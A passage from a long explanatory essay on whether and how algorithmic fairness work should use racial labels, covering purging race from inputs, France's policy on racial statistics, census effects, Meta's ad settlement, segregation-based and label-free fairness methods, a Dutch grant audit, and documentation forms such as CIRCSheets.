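Neighborhood and bank both meet this condition. Income would not, because it is correlated with race but also helps to predict repayment within each race. The lender would have to decide how much of income's predictive power may come from its link with race, which the formula does not determine. So Gamal seems right about the contested cases, though a formal test can still identify some clear ones.

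### Purging race from the inputs

Some economists and lawyers propose to avoid the definition altogether by "purging" the effect of race from every input. This takes two steps:

1. Train the model with race included, so that it can estimate the contribution of each input separately from that of race.
2. When making predictions, give everyone the same average value for race.

In the loan example, the first step would produce

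Chance of repaying = 0.6 − 0.2A + 0 × North + 0 × Bank X

where North is 1 for people in the north, and Bank X is 1 for its customers. The average of A is 0.5, so the second step gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying. The lender no longer favors northerners. If northerners in both groups really were better at repaying, the purged model would still favor them, and group 0 would still get more loans.

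Gamal objects that this method treats race as separate from its proxies, even though officials have often used those proxies to decide someone's race. Late nineteenth-century census-takers had to classify people of mixed Native American and white ancestry partly by whether they lived among white people or Indians. Courts examined people's hair and noses to determine their race. Gamal argues that the race column is itself a proxy for shared beliefs about who belongs in which category, so removing race from the other columns cannot make the result race-neutral.

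In the extreme case where a clerk had put everyone from the south in group 1, column A and the neighborhood column would contain the same information, and no calculation could separate their effects. When people report their own race, the columns differ enough for the calculation to work. Gamal's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt the name "race-neutral" but a weaker reason to reject the method, which stops the imaginary lender from rejecting southerners merely because they are probably in group 1. However, the method requires race labels for training, so a lender that refuses to collect them cannot use it.

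Another approach is to leave the inputs unchanged and examine the model's decisions. Gamal prefers this in some respects, but notes that somebody must still decide how large a racial gap is acceptable. This approach needs labels or estimates of race too.

### France, where the state mostly does not record race

The French constitution promises equality before the law "without distinction of origin, race or religion". A 1978 law forbids organizations to collect data on racial or ethnic origin, with some exceptions. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity and discrimination could use objective data, such as birthplace, but could not rest on race or ethnic origin. Defenders of the policy say that a republic should not divide its citizens by race. They also cite the German occupation, when French police used registers of Jews to find people for deportation.

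Researchers in France can still learn a good deal. The national statistics office reported that deaths in March and April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, were 22% higher than a year before among people born in France, but 114% higher among people born in sub-Saharan Africa. In a 2010 résumé experiment by Claire Adida, David Laitin and Marie-Anne Valfort, an applicant with a Senegalese surname received callbacks from 21% of employers when she had a Christian first name and 8% when she had a Muslim one. Other researchers watched police at five places in Paris, classified passersby by appearance, and reported in 2009 that Black people were about six times as likely as white people to be stopped, and Arab people nearly eight times.

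But birthplace cannot distinguish a Black citizen whose grandparents were all born in Paris from her white neighbor. A French bank also cannot routinely compare its loan approvals by race. Experiments can show discrimination among the employers they test, but they are a poor way to monitor every employer or detect a harmful change in one bank's model. In 2025 the French census added an optional question about parents' birthplace, which helps identify the children of immigrants. Some unions and civil rights groups urged people not to answer, partly because they feared a future government might misuse the data.

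France's policy against collecting racial statistics has not stopped the police or employers from treating people differently by race. The policy might still have made race less important than it would otherwise have been, but we can't observe how France would have developed with racial statistics.

### Does recording a label strengthen the category?

Good evidence would come from comparing similar places where only some began recording a category. Researchers could check whether people in those that did came to describe themselves by the category, treat others differently because of it, or see it as the cause of inequality. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave one reason to expect such effects. People who learn how others classify them may interpret and change their own behavior accordingly, which he called the "looping effect".

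Brazil provides a fairly close test of whether people adopt racial labels because the state records them or because it attaches benefits to them. Brazilians long preferred to describe color with everyday words such as *moreno* (brown), which never appeared on the census form. *How States Make Race* (Bailey, Fialho and Loveman, 2018) compared large surveys from 1995 and 2008, before and after the government turned to policies that target people by race. By 2008 more people were using the state's categories to describe themselves. The everyday words had remained common through more than a century of census-taking, so the new benefits probably contributed more to this change than the recording of race did. Campaigns by the Black movement may also explain part of it.

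*Unmixing for Race Making in Brazil* describes an experiment that supports this reading. When the survey question mentioned quotas for black people, the share of people who chose "black" nearly doubled. This is good evidence that benefits affect people's answers, though those answers may not reflect a lasting identity. Benefits can also lead officials to classify people more strictly. In 2004 the University of Brasília set up a committee to check applicants' photographs, and in 2007 it accepted one identical twin as Black and rejected his brother, a decision it later reversed.

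In *Census Enumeration and Group Conflict*, Lieberman and Singh (2017) examined more than 1,000 census questionnaires from over 150 countries to look for effects on ethnic conflict. Counting ethnic groups was associated with more competition and violence between them, including civil war. Lieberman and Singh argue that the census hardens boundaries between groups, and they use religious conflict in India as a case study. But governments may be more likely to count groups that are already rivals, so conflict could lead to counting rather than the reverse.

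Lange, Amasyali and Jeong (2021), in *Communalizing Colonial Policies and Postcolonial Ethnic Warfare*, distinguished between recording ethnic and religious communities and treating them unequally in the former British Empire. Census categories for these communities had limited or mixed effects on later ethnic war. Giving communities unequal representation in legislatures and security forces increased the odds of war.

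Political institutions seem to matter as well. *Hear nothing, see nothing, say nothing* (Strand and Urdal, 2014) finds that publishing data on identity is associated with a lower risk of armed conflict in countries with stable institutions and a higher risk in unstable ones. *Consociationalism and the politics of the census* compares Bosnia and Northern Ireland, which both share power between groups. It finds that groups mobilize around a census more when the power-sharing rules guarantee places to named groups, as Bosnia's do, than when the rules let people choose their own affiliations.

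These studies give some support to Benthall and Haynes, but mainly where a label affects who gets power or resources. A lender's private audit that estimates applicants' race is very different from a national census. The applicants may never learn their labels, so the looping effect is unlikely to start. A model that uses the label to decide who gets a loan would be a more plausible source of harm.

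Publishing an audit's results could also do harm. In a 2014 study, the psychologists Rebecca Hetey and Jennifer Eberhardt showed white Californian voters one of two videos of prisoners' photographs. In one video 25% of the prisoners were Black, and in the other 45% were. Just over half of those who saw the first video then signed a petition to soften a harsh sentencing law, compared with about a quarter of those who saw the second. The larger racial disparity seems to have made the punishment more acceptable, as step 4 of the cycle would predict. The study had only 62 participants, though, so it is a reason to present such figures carefully but not a strong argument against collecting them.

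### Surveillance, misuse and misrepresentation

Recording race also carries risks that would exist even if it did not strengthen the category. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) describes several, many of which would apply even to a category that nobody considers socially constructed. For example, users of the dating app Grindr became much less willing to share their HIV status after they learned that the company had passed it to analytics firms.

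Organizations may also use data for purposes people never agreed to. In 2019, the US government used demographic and criminal records to develop PATTERN, a tool for assessing prisoners' risk of reoffending and guiding their rehabilitation. In March 2020, officials began using it to help decide which prisoners could move to home confinement during the pandemic. Data from some people can also expose others. US immigration authorities bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants, including people whose own phones were not in the data.

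Better security does not fix misrepresentation, because encrypting a wrong answer does not correct it. A form may offer no category that fits a nonbinary person, or it may keep an old answer after someone's identity has changed.

Andrus and Villeneuve also worry about who decides what counts as fair. A company that collects the labels can choose which gaps to measure and then claim to be fair because it does well on those. Insurers have long defended charging some groups more as "actuarial fairness", meaning that people should pay for their own risk. An audit can even distract people from more basic questions, such as whether courts should jail people because of a statistical prediction at all. If they should not, making the predictions equally accurate for each race does not solve the problem.

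These are strong reasons to limit who holds racial data and for how long. They can outweigh the value of an audit, especially when a hostile government could demand the records. They are weaker reasons for a lender to collect no racial data, since it already has applicants' names, addresses and debts, and anyone who obtained those could often guess an applicant's race.

### Replies to the dilemma

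Hanna and colleagues reply that race "still has power" whether or not a dataset records it. A loan officer who looks down on Black applicants will still do so after the bank deletes the race column from its data. The argument is persuasive for familiar categories such as "Black" and "white", which gain little power from being recorded in one more dataset. It is less persuasive for a new category, or for an old one that universities start using to decide whom to admit.

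They also borrow the advice to "denaturalize without dematerializing" race, or to stop treating it as a fact of nature while still recognizing its effects. For example, an auditor could report that a model rejects people whom the records list as Black, and then look for the cause in the lender's data and rules. Public health researchers have similarly moved from studying the effects of race to studying the effects of racism. Benthall and Haynes partly accept that labels can be used this way. They warn that labels risk reifying race if there is no record of who assigned them, when and how, which implies that careful records reduce the risk.

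The most practical reply is that people cannot correct a disparity they have not noticed. Kim makes this point about model builders in *Race-Aware Algorithms*. Early in the pandemic, many American states and cities did not record the race of coronavirus patients, although federal health officials had asked them to. Andrus and Villeneuve say this obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* also lists hidden discrimination and invisibility to institutions among the dangers of not using demographic data.

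Having racial data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. But for a lender in a country with ordinary legal protections, ignoring race seems worse than using racial labels in a confidential audit. Without the labels, the lender's model could repeat existing inequality and the result would be hard to detect, while the audit would probably do little to entrench racial categories.

### Three kinds of system, and Facebook's "ethnic affinity"

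Benthall and Haynes offer a heuristic for working out how a system involves race by examining its software, input data and results.

| | Blind to race | A racial project | Enables users' racial projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Designed without reference to race | Designed to represent race or affect racial outcomes | Lets users act on their own ideas about race |
| Input data | No racial labels | Labels that someone else assigned | Labels that people chose for themselves |
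| Output | No racial labels | The system assigns a race | Users interpret the results in racial terms |

One system can belong in several columns. Facebook's "ethnic affinity" feature let advertisers include or exclude users it had classified as African American, Hispanic or Asian American. Facebook pointed out it did not ask users their race and based the categories on their activity, such as the pages they liked. The input data therefore had no racial labels, but the software assigned people to categories that closely resembled races, which made the feature a racial project. It also let advertisers carry out racial projects of their own. In 2016, ProPublica journalists showed they could use it to exclude Black, Hispanic and Asian American users from a housing advertisement, although federal law forbids racial discrimination in housing ads.

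Benthall and Haynes call Facebook's part in this neither racist nor anti-racist, because the same tool could serve many purposes, such as promoting a magazine to Black readers. But Omi and Winant, whose terms they use, call a project racist if it creates or reproduces racial domination. A menu that let landlords exclude Black users could do that, whatever its designers intended. The heuristic helps to locate race in a system, but the analyst still has to judge whether the system is racist.

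Facebook promised to withdraw the categories, but Till Speicher and colleagues found that advertisers could still discriminate with the platform's other targeting options. In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and settled the case. Meta agreed to remove targeting options that described protected groups or were "semantically or conceptually related" to them. It also stopped advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age or sex, or targeting an area with a radius of less than 15 miles.

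Gamal criticizes the settlement for judging whether a group is a racial proxy by its name. Meta can no longer offer a group called "African American affinity", but it can still use people's data to build groups and show each group different opportunities. She calls this process a new form of racialization. That label seems too broad for a category such as "parents with toddlers", which people enter and leave within a few years and do not inherit. Her point is stronger for a group with a neutral name whose members are nearly all Black.

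Meta also agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System", which compares an ad's viewers with the larger audience the advertiser selected. If 20% of the selected audience is Black but only 10% of viewers are, the system tries to show the ad to more Black users. Meta still does not ask users their race, so it estimates race from names and locations. The company first assigned racial labels to help advertisers choose an audience, and later to check who saw the ads.

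Gamal objects that the settlement left Meta and the government to agree in private on how much disparity to allow. They announced targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, 81% of housing ads had to have viewers whose estimated racial makeup differed from that of the selected audience by no more than 10%. The system cannot correct the advertiser's choice of audience, so an ad aimed at an area where almost everyone is white can meet the target while reaching almost no one who isn't white.

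## Finding groups from patterns of segregation instead of official categories

Benthall and Haynes propose a third option for a lender that wants neither to record race nor to ignore it. A computer would find groups that live apart from each other or rarely mix, and a fairness method would use those groups as column A. They reason that segregation sustains racial inequality, so a system that treats segregated groups alike could reduce that inequality without assigning anyone a race. Nobody seems to have tried this yet. Researchers have tested several other methods that don't use racial labels, but they usually needed the labels to check whether the methods worked.

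### Measuring segregation between known groups

Sociologists who measure segregation usually start with people's races and ask how unevenly the groups live across a city. A widely used measure is the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ × Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in census tract i, and W and B are the totals for the city. Suppose a city has two tracts, one with 80 white and 20 Black residents and the other with 20 white and 80 Black residents.

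D = ½ × (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6

This means 60% of the Black residents would have to move for the two groups to be spread across the tracts in the same proportions. The index depends on where officials draw tract boundaries. If they merged these two tracts into one, D would fall to 0 even though nobody had moved.

People can also live side by side and still have separate friends, colleagues and schools. The assortativity coefficient measures this kind of separation in a network of social ties:

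r = (Σ eᵢᵢ − Σ aᵢbᵢ) ÷ (1 − Σ aᵢbᵢ)

The term eᵢᵢ is the share of ties that connect two members of group i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of ties that start and end in that group. The sum of aᵢbᵢ is therefore the share of ties we would expect within groups if people chose their friends without regard to group. If two groups have the same number of ties and 80% of all ties are within a group, r = (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The value of r would be 0 if people mixed at random and 1 if nobody had a friend in the other group.

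Both formulas need a group label for every person. Benthall and Haynes instead want to start with patterns of segregation and use them to find the groups.

### How the proposed method would work

The version for neighborhoods has five steps.

1. Collect facts about each person's appearance, social class and origins, and code each one as yes or no.
2. Add up the answers in each census tract and turn them into shares.
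3. Use principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize data with many variables, to find the weighted sum of features that varies most from tract to tract.
4. Calculate this weighted sum for each person.
5. Choose a threshold and put people above it in one group and people below it in the other. These groups become column A.

Take four tracts of equal size and two features.

| Tract | Has darker skin | Has a Caribbean grandparent |
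|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% |

Each feature averages 50% across the tracts and has a variance of 0.125, so the total variance is 0.25. The two features rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.12. The direction of greatest variation weights them equally and has a variance of 0.125 + 0.12 = 0.245, which is 98% of the total. The other 2% comes from small differences between the two features.

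Because the weights are equal, a person's score is in effect the number of features they have, which is 0, 1 or 2. The mean is 1, which is a natural threshold. It separates people with both features from people with neither, but anyone with exactly one feature falls on it.

If the two features were unrelated within each tract, 26% of residents would have exactly one of them. The method finds a direction in the data but doesn't set a boundary between groups, so the programmer would have to decide where to put these people. Group 1 would contain 37% of the population if she left them out and 63% if she included them. Including them would resemble the one-drop rule, because one sign of membership would be enough to make someone a member.

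Principal component analysis also doesn't determine which group is worse off, because reversing the sign of every score fits the data equally well. A rule meant to protect a lower-status group would therefore need more information.

For social networks, Benthall and Haynes suggest adding together the features of each pair of connected people and then looking for the greatest variation among the pairs. This version can favor a feature that plays no part in segregation over one that is completely segregated. Suppose everyone has the same number of friends, half the population is left-handed, and people choose friends without regard to handedness. Suppose also that 10% of people have darker skin and are friends only with one another. The number of left-handers in a pair would have a variance of 0.5, while the number of people with darker skin would have a variance of only 0.36, so the method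 would favor handedness. The assortativity coefficient would reveal the mistake, since it is 0 for handedness and 1 for skin color, but Benthall and Haynes suggest calculating it only after the method has chosen the groups.

### What a test would have to show

Benthall and Haynes said in 2019 that they had not implemented or tested their design, and no later test seems to have appeared. They describe a possible test, which would involve collecting people's racial labels along with the other features, running the method without the labels, and checking how closely the resulting groups match the labels.

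If the groups matched race almost perfectly, the lender would have done a lot of work to recreate the race column it wanted to avoid. If they matched poorly, critics could say that the method did not address racial inequality, as Benthall and Haynes acknowledge. They add that a mismatch might also reveal social divisions that official categories miss. For example, immigrants from two regions of the same country might live apart in some city and have unequal opportunities, though no official form distinguishes them.

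But a mismatch could simply reflect income. In a city where rich and poor people live further apart than Black and white people do, income could account for most of the main direction of variation. The method would then put well-off Black families in the same group as well-off white ones, and an audit using those groups could miss a lender that discriminated against the Black families. The result would also depend on how many features of each kind the programmer included, so ten questions about money and one about skin color would shift the groups toward class.

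The method also requires far more personal data than a race column. Public Books' *Understanding Race with AI*, a later version of the proposal for general readers, calls the new groups "quasi-racial categories". It suggests that software could read people's features from driver's license photographs and that a genealogical database could supply their ancestry. Institutions would have to update the data regularly. The article accepts that many people may balk at this but argues that fairness needs more data. The plan would hardly reassure a lender that already worries about storing one sensitive fact per applicant.

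Even a successful match would not show that the new groups do less to reify race. Benthall and Haynes describe the effect of such a system on racial politics as a hypothesis that might take a long-term study to confirm.

### Can the new groups replace race?

Hanna and colleagues agree with Benthall and Haynes about the problem, and they like that the proposal fits its measure to one inequality, spatial segregation. But they object to using the new groups in place of race.

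One objection to replacing race in a dataset is that it ignores how people already sort one another. Suppose an employer rejects applicants he thinks are Black. If the algorithm has put half of them in group 0 because they live in mixed neighborhoods, an audit comparing groups 0 and 1 will understate his discrimination. This is a strong objection to dropping racial labels altogether, but it would not apply to an auditor who used the new groups as a second check.

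Hanna and colleagues also point out that race works differently in different institutions. Groups based on where people live may mean little in a study of courts, schools or hiring, even though all of these are connected to housing. Benthall and Haynes could reply that their network version can use ties between classmates or coworkers. That would help with schools and workplaces, but a police officer who stops a stranger is reacting to what he sees, which may have nothing to do with the stranger's friendships.

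Their remaining objection is that people would interpret the new groups as races anyway. Genomics researchers warn that genetic ancestry is not race, yet customers of home DNA tests often interpret their results in racial terms. If a bank announced that its algorithm had found a "group 1" whose members mostly had dark skin and African ancestors, most people would see that group as a race. Judges might too, since the Supreme Court treated ancestry as a proxy for race in the Hawaiian voting case. This objection is weaker if the groups are used only in a confidential audit, but so is the worry about reifying race that motivated the proposal.

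Benthall and Haynes select appearance, class and ancestry as features because people use these to decide someone's race. But without some prior idea of race, a programmer would have no reason to include skin color and leave out height or handedness. The algorithm therefore starts from existing ideas about race, though it can combine them in new ways. Including every available feature would avoid this, but the largest division in many cities might then be between students and retirees.

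### Other methods that avoid given labels

Other researchers find groups from a model's errors or decisions instead of from segregation. Their methods have different requirements and guarantees.

| Method | What goes in | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training | Training data and the size of the smallest group to protect | A limit on the average error of any group at least that large |
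| Multicalibration | Training data and a collection of overlapping subgroups | Predicted chances that are about right within every subgroup |
| Clustering | Data, a model's decisions and a measure of bias | Nothing about protected groups, though a test can limit false alarms |

### Training for the worst case

Programmers usually train a model to make its average error as small as possible, which can leave a small group with large errors. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, instead minimize the highest average error that could result from giving some people in the data more weight than others. The permitted change in weights depends on the share α of the population in the smallest group:

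Rₖ ≤ R(r), where r = (1/α − 1)²

Rₖ is the average error for group k, and R(r) is the highest average error possible when the data is reweighted within a distance r of the original. For a group that makes up 20% of the population, r is 16. The programmer doesn't need to know who is in the group. The training ignores everyone whose error is below a cutoff and squares the amount above the cutoff for everyone else, so large errors count heavily.

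This limit can be very loose for yes-or-no decisions. Among the 200 imaginary loan applicants, the lender makes 20 mistakes in each group of 100, counting both rejected repayers and approved non-repayers, so each group has an error rate of 20%. But the worst possible set of 50 applicants contains all 40 mistakes, an error rate of 80%. Training for the worst case would concentrate on those 40 people, who may have nothing in common except that the model was wrong about them.

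Hashimoto and colleagues were mainly concerned with services that lose the users they serve badly. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers, and the model was similarly accurate for both. One group became slightly smaller by chance, the retrained model then served that group worse, and more of its members left. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy for the shrinking group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. With worst-case training, accuracy for that group stayed at about 80%.

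Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text autocomplete with 1,000 responses from online workers, who retyped tweets in either African American or standard American English. When African American English was the minority dialect, worst-case training raised the median satisfaction of people typing it from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. The share who said they would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%, with only a slight drop for standard English. Because the workers were copying assigned tweets, this is indirect evidence about how speakers of each dialect would react. They call the method "unsuitable for high-stakes fairness applications" such as loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the group it protects may not have suffered discrimination.

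To avoid focusing on isolated errors, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train a second model to predict, from people's features and outcomes, where the first model makes large errors. They then train the first model with more weight on those regions, and alternate between the two steps. Errors scattered among unrelated applicants get little extra weight, because no simple pattern identifies them.

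They compared this with ordinary training and with the method of Hashimoto and colleagues on three datasets. The scores below are for the racial or sex group on which each model performed worst. A score is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Hashimoto and colleagues' method | Lahoti and colleagues' method |
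|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school admission) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The new method improved results slightly on two datasets and not at all on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues think one reason is that the other columns in COMPAS predict race poorly. A simple model could guess race correctly for 90% of people in Adult and 94% in LSAC, but only 61% in COMPAS. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, since most people in Adult and LSAC are white and a model could do well by always guessing "white". Still, the method can help a hidden group only if other data indicate who belongs to it, so it depends on the same proxies that allow a model to discriminate without a race column.

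Improving the score for the worst-off group is also different from narrowing the gap between groups. Lahoti and colleagues tried a method that uses labels to equalize error rates. It narrowed the gap in false alarms, but on the Adult dataset it scored 0.835 for the worst-off group, lower than ordinary training did. Someone who wants equal treatment might prefer the narrower gap, while a patient whose illness a model keeps missing would probably prefer better predictions.

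Later work has found more reasons for caution. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) criticizes leading methods for giving weight to high-error examples without considering how much each contributes to the model. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, warn that the "least advantaged group" may consist mostly of misclassified cases, so helping it may do little for disadvantaged communities. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that even with accurate group labels, a model can have low training error for a minority group and still do badly on new members of that group. Strongly limiting how closely the model fits its training data can reduce this problem.

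*EQPO* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from medicine. Its training method sorts cases into clusters without demographic labels and gives some clusters more weight. Compared with a standard method, it improved a medical model's results for 25 of 33 demographic groups. The clusters partly reflected age, since one contained many more of the oldest patients than another (33% against 3%). On a set of chest X-rays, though, the score improved by 34% for men and 24% for women, so a method can help most groups without helping the smaller or worse-served ones most.

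### Accuracy within many overlapping subgroups

A model is calibrated if about half of the people it gives a 50% chance of repaying do repay. A model can be calibrated overall but not for particular groups. Suppose it gives 40 loan applicants a 50% chance, and 20 of them repay. If 14 of the 20 northerners repay but only 6 of the 20 southerners do, the model underestimates northerners' chances of repaying and overestimates southerners'.

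Multicalibration requires the predictions to be about right within every subgroup S in a chosen collection:

|P(Y = 1 | S, prediction = v) − v| ≤ α

Here v is any probability the model predicts, and α is now the permitted error, not the size of a group. The subgroups can overlap, so one applicant might count as a northerner, a renter and a person under 30. A simple algorithm checks each subgroup, corrects any predictions that are too far off, and repeats this until none are. In the example, it would change the predictions to 70% for northerners and 30% for southerners, reducing the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.21.

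*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that a multicalibrated predictor exists for any collection of large subgroups, and that it need be only slightly more complex than a description of the subgroups. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) says that the corrections used to achieve multicalibration never increase the squared error, but do make the model more complicated.

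The guarantee covers only the subgroups in the collection. If Hmong applicants are not in it and no combination of the other features identifies them, the model can be badly wrong about them. Multicalibration also allows unequal approval rates. In the original loan example, a perfectly calibrated model would predict a higher average chance of repayment for group 0, so a lender could approve more of that group.

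Test results conflict on whether the extra work is worthwhile. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmarks where training with ordinary calibration gave better multicalibration than setting data aside for a separate correction step. *MCGrad* (2025), which describes a commercially used multicalibration tool, reports improvements that a common method of ordinary calibration did not achieve. Both findings may be right, since companies with a great deal of data lose less by setting some aside.

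*MCGrad* also reports that many engineers struggled to define protected groups and had little guidance on how to do it. Companies are more likely to use the tool because it doesn't require engineers to define these groups, but this also lets engineers meet its requirements without considering which groups the law protects or who might be harmed by an error.

### An audit of Dutch student grants

Auditors can also use clustering to examine a system that is already making decisions. Bogen (2024), in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, calls this "cohort discovery", which means looking for groups with bad outcomes without naming any demographic trait. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried it on a system the Dutch government used from 2012 to 2023.

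Dutch students could receive a larger grant if they lived away from their parents. To decide whom to investigate for false claims, the education agency gave students a risk score based mainly on their type of education, their age and their distance from their parents. A 19-year-old in the lowest levels of vocational education who lived within a kilometer of her parents would typically score 114 ("very high"). A university student of the same age who lived more than 50 kilometers away would score 16 ("very low"). The agency scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the government apologized for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

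Holstege and colleagues gave the clustering program no information about migration background. It started with all students in one cluster and repeatedly split whichever cluster varied most in how often the agency had rated students "high risk". Clusters chosen for their differences tend to look different even by chance, so the researchers held back 20% of the data to test the results. For 2014, the program found three clusters among 214,599 students.

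| Typical students | Number | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, living far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational education, living near parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster with the most high-risk ratings also had the largest share of students with a non-European background. Data from 2019 showed a similar pattern, with two clusters. Holstege and colleagues conclude that the tool can help people decide where to look for discrimination but cannot establish it.

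The result is less impressive than it first appears because the program grouped students by education, age and distance, the same three facts that largely determined the risk score. The agency's rules gave high scores to vocational students living near their parents, so the program was bound to find that group. The evidence of discrimination came from the last column of the table, which the researchers estimated from the national statistics office's figures on where students and their parents were born. Without those figures, they would have known that the agency suspected vocational students, but not that this suspicion fell heavily on the children of immigrants.

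The clusters would also be a poor substitute for migration background in deciding whom to compensate. The estimates imply that only about 35% of students with a non-European background were in the high-risk cluster, and that most students in that cluster did not have such a background. Compensating everyone in the cluster would have left out nearly two-thirds of the students whose treatment prompted the apology, though some of those left out may never have received a high score.

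## Keeping the labels and changing how they are used

Many critics of racial labels would rather improve them than replace them. Hanna and colleagues want researchers to explain their categories, collect several measures of race where possible, and match the measure to the harm they suspect. They also want researchers to study racism instead of a "race effect", start from the concerns of the people a system affects, and ask early on whether anyone should build it. Most of these reforms are easy to adopt, but there is little evidence so far about whether they change what institutions do.

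### Who assigned the label, when and how

If a racial label is the record of an event in which somebody classified a person, a dataset can store the event as well as the result. An entry for one job applicant might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Label | Black and Hispanic |
| Who assigned it | The applicant |
| When | March 3, 2026 |
| How | Online form with seven boxes, any number allowed |
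| Purpose | Checking for discrimination |
| Later changes | Software merged the two answers into "Hispanic" on June 1 |

The last field matters because researchers often recode existing labels. In their study of late race records, Gosciak and colleagues used simple text rules to sort patients' entries into the official categories. They expected these rules to miss multiracial patients more often than other patients.

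Records of this kind also help when one institution builds a model and another uses it. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) examines medical risk models in this situation. Suppose researchers find that 10% of people recorded as white develop a disease. A clinic then uses the model with a newer form that has a separate Middle Eastern box. If a fifth of the researchers' white group would have ticked that box, and their risk is 30%, the risk for everyone else in the group is only 5%:

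(0.2 × 30%) + (0.8 × 5%) = 10%

A doctor who applied the 10% figure to patients who ticked "White" on the new form would estimate their risk at twice its true value. She could notice the error only if the model came with a description of the old form.

Some researchers already document their labels well. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which adds labels to a huge collection of web images, describes its categories as perceived race. It states that no set of categories is objectively valid and reports that agreement on the labels varied considerably by category. Its categories still come mainly from earlier datasets.

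Official guidance has moved in the same direction. The Government of British Columbia recommends that researchers justify their use of race, describe how they measured it, and not attribute its effects to biology. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) includes the argument that no single way of classifying multiracial people is best for all medical research, because the right choice depends on how racism is thought to affect the illness being studied.

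### Mickel's CIRCSheets

Mickel turned these ideas into a form called CIRCSheets, which the makers of a dataset or model fill in. It has 25 questions under five headings. Mickel completed one for the COMPAS data as an example.

| Heading | What the makers explain | Mickel's answers for COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Categories (9 questions) | Which categories they used and why; whether they treat an ethnicity such as Hispanic as a race; where multiracial people and ethnic groups fit; how a model encodes the categories; whom the categories hide | Six categories, with no reason given. Hispanic counts as a race. Middle Eastern people are probably under "Caucasian" and Pacific Islanders under "Other". |
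| Racialization (5) | Who decided each person's race; whether anyone asked about physical features or cultural background; how the labels could be wrong; what is known about the source of an older dataset | Nobody has said who decided. Some "Hispanic" and "Other" labels may be wrong. |
| Cultural context (3) | Which society the data are for; whether others will use them elsewhere; what could then go wrong | The United States. Use elsewhere is unlikely but could misrepresent people. |
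| Multiracial and panethnic people (4) | How the data represent them; whether a person can have several labels; whether the labels convey both race and ethnicity; whom they serve badly | One label per person, which serves Black Latinos badly. |
| Knowledge and positionality (4) | The backgrounds of the makers, the annotators and whoever fills in the sheet; whom they consulted | Unknown, except that the person who filled in the sheet grew up in the United States. |

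"Panethnic" refers to groups such as Latinos that bring together people of several origins and often several races.

Many of the entries on the COMPAS sheet are unknown. The sheet could still save a researcher time, because she would learn before starting that she cannot use the data to find out how the model treats Black Hispanic defendants. But it cannot recover information that the sheriff's office never recorded, so a sheet is most useful if the people who collect the data fill it in as they collect it.

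Mickel also ran an experiment to show that the makeup of broad categories matters. She trained simple models to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data, without race as an input, and varied which racial groups were in the training data. Overall accuracy barely changed (67.4% to 68.0%), but accuracy for Hispanic defendants ranged from 61.8% to 64.7%. The share of Hispanic non-reoffenders who the models wrongly predicted would reoffend ranged from 15.8% to 22.8%.

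These percentages are consistent with a test group of 102 Hispanic defendants, in which the range in accuracy would amount to three people and the range in false alarms to four. Mickel's general point is plausible, but differences this small are weak evidence for it.

Nobody else seems to have published a completed CIRCSheet. Mickel checked the form with scholars of sociology, Black studies and Latinx studies, but did not test whether it changes the categories researchers choose. *The Critical Race Framework Study* describes a similar tool for judging public health research and applies it to twenty studies, all of which discussed their use of race poorly or not at all. This suggests a need for better records, but it is not evidence that filling in a form improves the research.

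### Studying racism, and asking whether to build the system

An analyst can sometimes find a racial problem without analyzing race. Hanna and colleagues cite a study by Rashida Richardson and others that examined 13 places where police used software to predict crime. In nine of them, the software used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. A city that knew this would have good reason to reject the software before comparing its error rates by race.

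Hanna and colleagues also quote the technology critic J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who argues that people should reject the caging of human beings instead of merely disputing how an algorithm defines protected classes. This objection is strong against sentencing tools but less helpful to an employer with thousands of applications, who must still choose among them somehow. The résumé experiment with Greg and Jamal showed that human screeners also have a poor record, so the employer has to compare the model with its realistic alternatives.

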